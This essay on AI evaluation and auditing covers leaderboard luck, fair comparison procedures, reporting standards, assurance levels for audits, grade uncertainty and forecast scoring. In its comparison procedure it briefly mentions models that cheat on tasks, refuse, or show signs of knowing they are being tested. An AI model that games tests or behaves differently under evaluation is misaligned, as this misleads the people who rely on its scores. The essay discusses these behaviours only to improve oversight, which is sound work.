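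ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 1502 ± 8 points after 5,842 votes in Arena's overall ranking for late November 2026. If ±8 is the usual 95% margin, the standard deviation is about 4 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then, on average, score 2.0 standard deviations too high by luck alone, or about 8 points, which is enough to move from eighth place to fifth.

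New votes on the released model will gradually remove the effect of that luck, as long as Arena starts its count afresh. But developers will still benefit from what private testing taught them about voters' preferences. Meta had already shown the problem that spring, when it got a high rating for a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation. The version it released to the public did much worse. Arena's operators said Meta should have made the tuning clearer, and tightened their policies in response.

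By November 2026, the published ranking included vote counts and error margins. According to ITHome, differences within the margin count as ties, and new models need a minimum number of votes to appear. These are good rules for dealing with chance, but readers can't tell from vote counts how many private versions a developer tried first.

The ranking also measures which answers voters prefer, and a model can write likeable answers without being better at hard problems, so Arena's ratings shouldn't replace a capability test. First and tenth place were only 26 points apart, so on the usual Elo scale the leader would win about 54% of votes against the tenth model. None of the top ten came from OpenAI, whose GPT-6.2 Astra had just got a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. On Arena's separate ranking for web design, Fable 5.2 came first.

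### A procedure for a fair comparison

OpenAI's May 2026 guidance covers much of what a fair comparison needs, but evaluators also score OpenAI's own models, and some of the advice would favor the company. For comparing coding agents, OpenAI suggests its own Codex CLI as an example of a shared setup. Rivals can inspect Codex CLI because it is open source, but their models may well work better in their own tools. Other parts of the advice are less self-serving, since drawing out a model's full hacking ability can also make the model look more dangerous.

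A reasonable procedure would go like this:

1. Decide what the comparison is for before testing anything. OpenAI separates claims about the most a model can do, claims about how models compare under the same conditions, and claims about how well safeguards resist attack. Each needs a different setup.
2. Spend equal effort on each model. This means the same amount of staff time for improving prompts and tools, and the same chance for each developer to give advice. It doesn't mean identical prompts.
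3. Run every model on both a shared setup and its own best setup, and report both scores. If the order changes, say so instead of choosing a winner.
4. State the budget for each run, including tokens, attempts, time and money, and test at more than one level. If scores are still rising at the highest level, describe them as lower bounds.
5. Read a sample of the transcripts from every model, looking for cheating, refusals, broken tasks and signs that the model knew it was in a test. Where the treatment of these cases changes the result, publish the score under each treatment.
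6. Count every version of a model that the developer submitted, and set the same limit for all developers.
7. Keep the questions private where possible and replace them regularly.

OpenAI suggests reporting the expected cost of a success as well as the success rate. A model that breaks into a system on 10% of attempts at $20 each costs an attacker about $200 per success, while one that succeeds half the time at $150 per attempt costs $300. The model with the lower success rate is therefore cheaper to use if the attacker can keep trying without getting caught.

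Keeping test questions private can prevent an evaluator from testing every model. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 required the company to retain data from users' requests, so ARC Prize at first declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. A developer that wants a comparable score should have to offer evaluators a way to test its model without handing over the questions.

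Replacing a test also breaks the link with earlier scores unless some models take both versions. When METR enlarged its set of tasks and moved to different testing software, it reported the change and retested models under the new conditions. ARC Prize will face the same task when it launches ARC-AGI-4, which it plans to do in early 2027. According to Faisal, the new test will require models to invent new ideas, so it may measure a different ability. Running old models on it would help show whether the two scales can be joined.

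## Reporting a score so that outsiders can check it

Most people who rely on a score can't test the model or read the developer's records. They have only the evaluator's report, and most published results leave out the information needed to check them.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and measure, at least one basic setting was missing, usually the temperature or the limit on output length. For tests of AI agents, the plan and the limits of the test were always missing. On 180 pairs of model and test that both developers and outsiders had reported, outsiders gave about 17% of the basic settings and developers gave none. The database draws partly on leaderboards, so some of the missing settings may exist in documents it doesn't include.

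Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the pairs. Of the 181 cases where they could compare results from several organisations on the same measure, 94 showed a difference of more than 5%. Some of those differences may be due to chance, which the 5% threshold doesn't account for, but a reader can't tell without the settings.

### What a report should contain

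A report on the invented model Alder could cover the essentials in seven entries:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | The evaluator tested version 3.1 for hacking ability, with safeguards on and off. It did not test unreleased models, because the developer refused. |
| Ties | The developer paid no fee but supplied free use of its models worth $200,000. One of the five assessors left the company 14 months ago. |
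| Evidence | The assessors read the incident log for January to June and interviewed six staff. They did not see the training data. The developer redacted two passages, one of which contained evidence against the main conclusion. |
| Item scores | Monitoring of internal agents gets 50 out of 100, because staff review alerts only on weekdays. An appendix gives the other 39 scores with reasons. |
| Disagreement | Two assessors scored every item separately, with a kappa of 0.71. They differed most on security, where one gave 40 and the other 70. |
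| Uncertainty | Alder solved 83 of 100 tasks. The 95% confidence interval is 74% to 89%. |
| Expiry | The score lapses on June 1, 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the model, gives it new tools or loosens a safeguard. |

Why an evaluator left something out matters as much as what it left out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to say whether they skipped a subject because it didn't apply, because they ran out of time or because the company denied access. They also think auditors should draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An evaluator that works from public documents can be just as open about what it didn't see. For example, the Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it.

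The confidence interval in the table comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from ISED, Canada's innovation ministry. If another model solved 87 of the 100 tasks, a different set of similar tasks could easily have put Alder ahead, though readers might assume the other model was better.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a much longer checklist, developed with advice from 23 experts, for tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Under it, reports should include an example question, the exact version of the model, which safeguards were active and any changes to a published test. OpenAI, for instance, turned a multiple-choice test of laboratory protocols into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change is reasonable, but scores on the two versions aren't comparable.

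The most useful items on the STREAM checklist concern how results are interpreted. A report should state which results would have changed its conclusion, and whether the evaluator wrote this down before testing. An evaluator that decides beforehand that success on more than 20% of tasks is dangerous can't easily decide afterwards that 25% is fine. The report should also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean, and how long people had to study them before the model's release. McCaslin and colleagues say that their checklist measures the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can still get full marks if it is described thoroughly.

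Evaluators often try several prompts before settling on one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that they record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the score. Readers can then see whether the evaluators revised the prompt many more times for one model than for another.

Scores go out of date quickly, but few have an expiry date. The evidence for the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index ends on June 3, so someone who looked up the grades in August would have found nothing about the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July or OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face that month.

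Brundage and colleagues propose that a conclusion should lapse or drop to a lower level of confidence once its assumptions stop being true. Auditors would review things that change slowly, such as governance, once or twice a year, review releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to watch for changes in the product's behaviour. Deciding which changes should cancel a score is hard. A developer may adjust its filters every week, and if every adjustment cancelled the score, no score would last long enough to be useful. There is no agreed rule yet, so each report needs its own.

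### The four AI Assurance Levels

A reader also needs to know how thoroughly the evaluator investigated. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion about a company.

| Level | What the auditor does | What it could conclude | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Tests one system, typically for a few weeks, and takes most company statements on trust | Three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need more skilful elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
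| 2 (moderate) | Spends months, reruns a sample of the company's tests and interviews staff in several departments | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its own release rules for this model | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3 (high) | Monitors the company for years, with authority to examine anything | The company did no secret training run above an agreed size | Compromised monitoring equipment, collusion between several parties |
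| 4 (very high) | Verifies continuously, on the assumption that the company may be cheating | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to evade them | Completely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that a level 1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year. They recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Several of them work for organisations that would get more business if companies took this advice, though the descriptions of what each level can miss are candid.

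The levels measure the auditor's confidence, so an auditor could reach a level 3 conclusion that a company's safeguards are terrible. The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3, because audits at the first two levels can catch mistakes and sloppiness but are unlikely to catch a company that is deliberately deceiving the auditor.

Levels 3 and 4 aren't feasible yet, for three main reasons. First, auditors have to know that nothing important is missing. An employee could carry a copy of a model out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a developer could train a model that it never mentions. To rule out large secret projects, auditors would need to account for nearly all the developer's computing power, and the methods for proving what a set of chips was used for are still immature.

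The information that would convince an auditor is often what the company most needs to protect. Cryptography may eventually help. A zero-knowledge proof, for example, lets a company prove a statement about its private data without revealing the data, but researchers still need to make such proofs efficient enough to use at scale. Anthropic and the AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both the evaluator's tests and the developer's model, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use.

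Third, the checks would have to run continuously, since a company can switch off a safety feature moments after the auditor leaves. Keeping evaluators inside the company is a low-tech way to address this.

METR's new position at Anthropic therefore meets some of the requirements for level 3. But Anthropic withholds the model architecture, and level 3 also requires several accredited auditors, funding from someone other than the company, and an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports. Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be ready by early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Early 2027 is now only weeks away, and their estimate looks too optimistic.

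An evaluator could have deep access to security records and almost none to training data, so giving a single access level for a whole report may mislead. Stating the level next to each conclusion would be better.

### How much to trust a gap between two grades

The Future of Life Institute's summer index gave Anthropic 2.66 and OpenAI 2.28, on a scale where an A is worth 4. Outsiders can't check whether Anthropic would keep its 0.38 lead with different reviewers, because the institute keeps the grades they would need confidential.

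Suppose that all seven reviewers graded both companies in every domain (in reality, some skipped domains), and that their scores for each company had a standard deviation of 0.7. The average for each company then has a standard error of 0.7/√7 = 0.26, which is the typical error from having these seven reviewers instead of seven similar ones. If the errors in the two averages are unrelated, the standard error of the gap is:

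**√(0.26² + 0.26²) = 0.37**

The lead is about as large as its standard error, so another panel could plausibly have put OpenAI first.

But the same people graded both companies. A harsh reviewer probably lowers both scores, and this harshness cancels out when you subtract one score from the other. The better method is to work out each reviewer's own gap between Anthropic and OpenAI and see how much those seven gaps vary. If their standard deviation is only 0.3, the standard error is:

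**0.3/√7 = 0.11**

| Assumption | Standard error | 95% confidence interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' scores for the two companies are unrelated | 0.37 | −0.44 to 1.20 |
| Reviewers' own gaps vary by 0.3 | 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.66 |

In the second case, Anthropic's lead is fairly secure. Both spreads are invented, though, and readers need the individual grades to tell which case applies. Spreads of 0.7 and 0.3 can both be right only if the reviewers' scores for the two companies have a correlation of about 0.91, which would mean that the reviewers differ in strictness but almost agree on how the companies compare. If some reviewers care most about military contracts and others about technical research, the true standard error could be much closer to 0.37.

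For each pair of companies adjacent in the ranking, the institute could publish how much the difference between their grades varies across reviewers, as a standard deviation. Outsiders could then calculate a confidence interval for the average difference without learning who gave which grade. The interval would account only for the choice of reviewers, not for gaps in the evidence they all used.

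Converting scores to letters makes small differences matter even more. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C in this edition. The published letters are consistent with a C+ cutoff of 2.3, which OpenAI missed by 0.02. If all seven reviewers had graded all six domains, raising about three of those 42 grades by one step (for example, from a C+ to a B-) would have prevented the downgrade.

### Checking the evaluator

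The simplest check on an evaluator is to have a second team score some of the same material. The second team should see the evidence but not the original scores. Somebody other than the evaluator should choose the sample, after the evaluator has finished scoring. If the second team's scores are lower by about the same amount on every item, the teams probably differ in strictness. If the scores differ in both directions, one or both teams are making mistakes, or the items are vague.

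Suppose a report contains 200 item scores and the second team redoes 40 of them, chosen at random. If 20 of the 200 are badly wrong, the sample is almost certain to include at least one. If only four are wrong, the sample has a 41% chance of missing them all. The second team should therefore also redo every item that the main conclusion depends on.

Redoing the scores won't reveal evidence that the first team never collected. To find that evidence, the second team has to repeat part of the investigation with the same access, as the re-checkers in Gujarat did. Brundage and colleagues suggest inspecting audits this way, though the AI developer would have to let in another set of outsiders.

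Brundage and colleagues also want a permanent body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which the United States created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. It inspects firms annually if they audit more than 100 public companies and every three years if they audit fewer, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). Its inspectors review a selection of a firm's audits to check whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. In its latest report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) listed deficiencies in three of the 64 audits it reviewed. A deficiency doesn't necessarily mean that the client's accounts were wrong, since an auditor can reach the correct opinion without gathering enough evidence.

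The PCAOB also pushes firms to improve by keeping some criticism of their quality control private for 12 months and publishing it if they haven't fixed the problems by then. It did this to one firm in March (PCAOB, 2026). A similar body for AI could do the same to an evaluator with poor conflict-of-interest rules.

The PCAOB's record also shows how hard it is to judge the overseer. These are the shares of inspected audits with serious deficiencies at the four largest firms:

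| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 16% | 26% | 26% | 20% | 8% |

The 2025 figure comes from Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (2026), and the earlier ones come from Thomson Reuters. Two firms outside the big four had rates of 33% and 34% in 2025, so the inspectors hadn't become lenient with everyone. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) is sceptical of the sudden drop. If the trend since 2022 had continued, the rate would have been about 17%. The PCAOB published a staff study alongside a much smaller improvement the previous year, but this time it offered no explanation.

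The four firms may have improved a great deal, or the inspectors may have become more lenient towards them. This is the problem of severity again, now applied to the inspectors who check the auditors. The PCAOB could investigate by having its current inspectors re-inspect a few audits from 2022, as anchors, without seeing the original findings.

An overseer also depends on whoever controls its budget. A levy on public companies and brokers pays for most of the PCAOB's work, but the SEC, the US markets regulator, approves the budget and cut it by 9.4% for 2026 (SEC, 2026). Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint the board of an AI overseer, and that many board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, so that it is harder for one government or industry to capture the overseer.

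Such a body would have fewer audits to review than the PCAOB. The 64 Deloitte audits probably outnumber all the deep audits ever done of frontier AI companies, so percentages would mean little for several years, and the body would do better to examine a few audits very thoroughly. It would need a law to give it real power, but philanthropists or insurers could pay for public reviews of evaluators' work in the meantime.

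### Comparing risk scores with what happens

An evaluator can pass all these checks and still be wrong about the risk, so outcome calibration matters too. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950:

**Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Suppose two evaluators estimate the chance that each of four systems will have a serious incident within a year:

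| System | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 10% | 25% | No |
| Birch | 20% | 25% | No |
| Cedar | 10% | 25% | No |
| Elm | 70% | 25% | Yes |

A's score is (0.01 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.09)/4 = 0.04, and B's is (0.06 + 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.56)/4 = 0.19. B was perfectly calibrated, because it said 25% every time and one system in four had an incident. But B's forecasts didn't help tell the systems apart, which the Brier score also penalises.

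Evaluators also get their best expected score by reporting the risk they believe in. An evaluator who believes the risk is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 by reporting 20%, and a worse score of 0.18 by reporting 5% to please the developer.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes works well for events that happen often, but poorly for catastrophes, which are the main concern of many AI risk reports. Suppose the true chance that a system causes a disaster is 1% a year, and one evaluator estimates 1% while another estimates 0.1%. After ten systems have run for ten years each, there is still a 37% chance that no disaster has happened. Both evaluators would then have nearly perfect scores, and the one who said 0.1% would score slightly better. Even in the long run, their average Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.0099 for the accurate evaluator and 0.0100 for the other. It would take many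 disasters to tell them apart.

A forecast can also be harder to check if the developer acts on it. If an evaluator gives a model a 30% chance of a serious incident and the developer responds by fixing the fault, the forecast will look too pessimistic, even though it served its purpose. Evaluators can partly avoid this by making the forecast conditional, for example on the developer releasing the model without further changes.

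A more practical test is to have evaluators forecast smaller events, such as whether someone will publish a universal jailbreak within a month of release, whether a second team will reproduce a result, or how the developer's next model will score on a hacking test. McCaslin and colleagues already ask for predictions of near-term performance. A careless evaluator making dozens of these forecasts a year would soon have a visibly bad record. A good record on jailbreaks would be only weak evidence that the same evaluator can estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it would be better than no record, which is what most evaluators have now.

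### What to keep secret

Everything above requires more disclosure, but some disclosure does harm. Published test questions can leak into training data, a published jailbreak gives attackers instructions, and a published training method helps competitors. These problems need different solutions.

To deal with leaked questions, ISED recommends keeping a large part of the test private. The evaluator can then compare a model's results on the public and private parts. If the parts are equally hard and a model gets 80% on the public one but 65% on the private one, it has probably seen the public questions or similar ones. Evaluators can also publish the result for each question without the question itself. A list showing that Alder failed question 47, a hard question about network security, lets outsiders recalculate the total and look for odd patterns without revealing the answer to any model.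 Outsiders can't check whether question 47 was fair, so a second team still needs to see it.

McCaslin and colleagues suggest leaving dangerous details out of the public report and showing them to a body such as a government AI institute, which then adds a signed statement about what it saw. The same method would work for trade secrets. ISED similarly distinguishes between what the public, trusted bodies and the developer should receive. The public still has to take the withheld details on trust, but it can rely on two organisations with different interests instead of one.

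Most commercial secrets also lose their value as competitors catch up, so a redaction, like a score, could have an expiry date. If Anthropic agreed that after, say, 18 months it would release the evidence it removed from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed, readers could eventually check whether METR had judged that evidence well. Both organizations would know this when METR wrote its conclusions and Anthropic chose what to redact.

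Leakage and trade secrecy are not good reasons to withhold the number of questions, the confidence interval, the disagreement between assessors, the evaluator's ties to the developer or the existence of a redaction. This information would not help someone build a weapon or copy a model, and an evaluator could add all of it to most reports in an afternoon.
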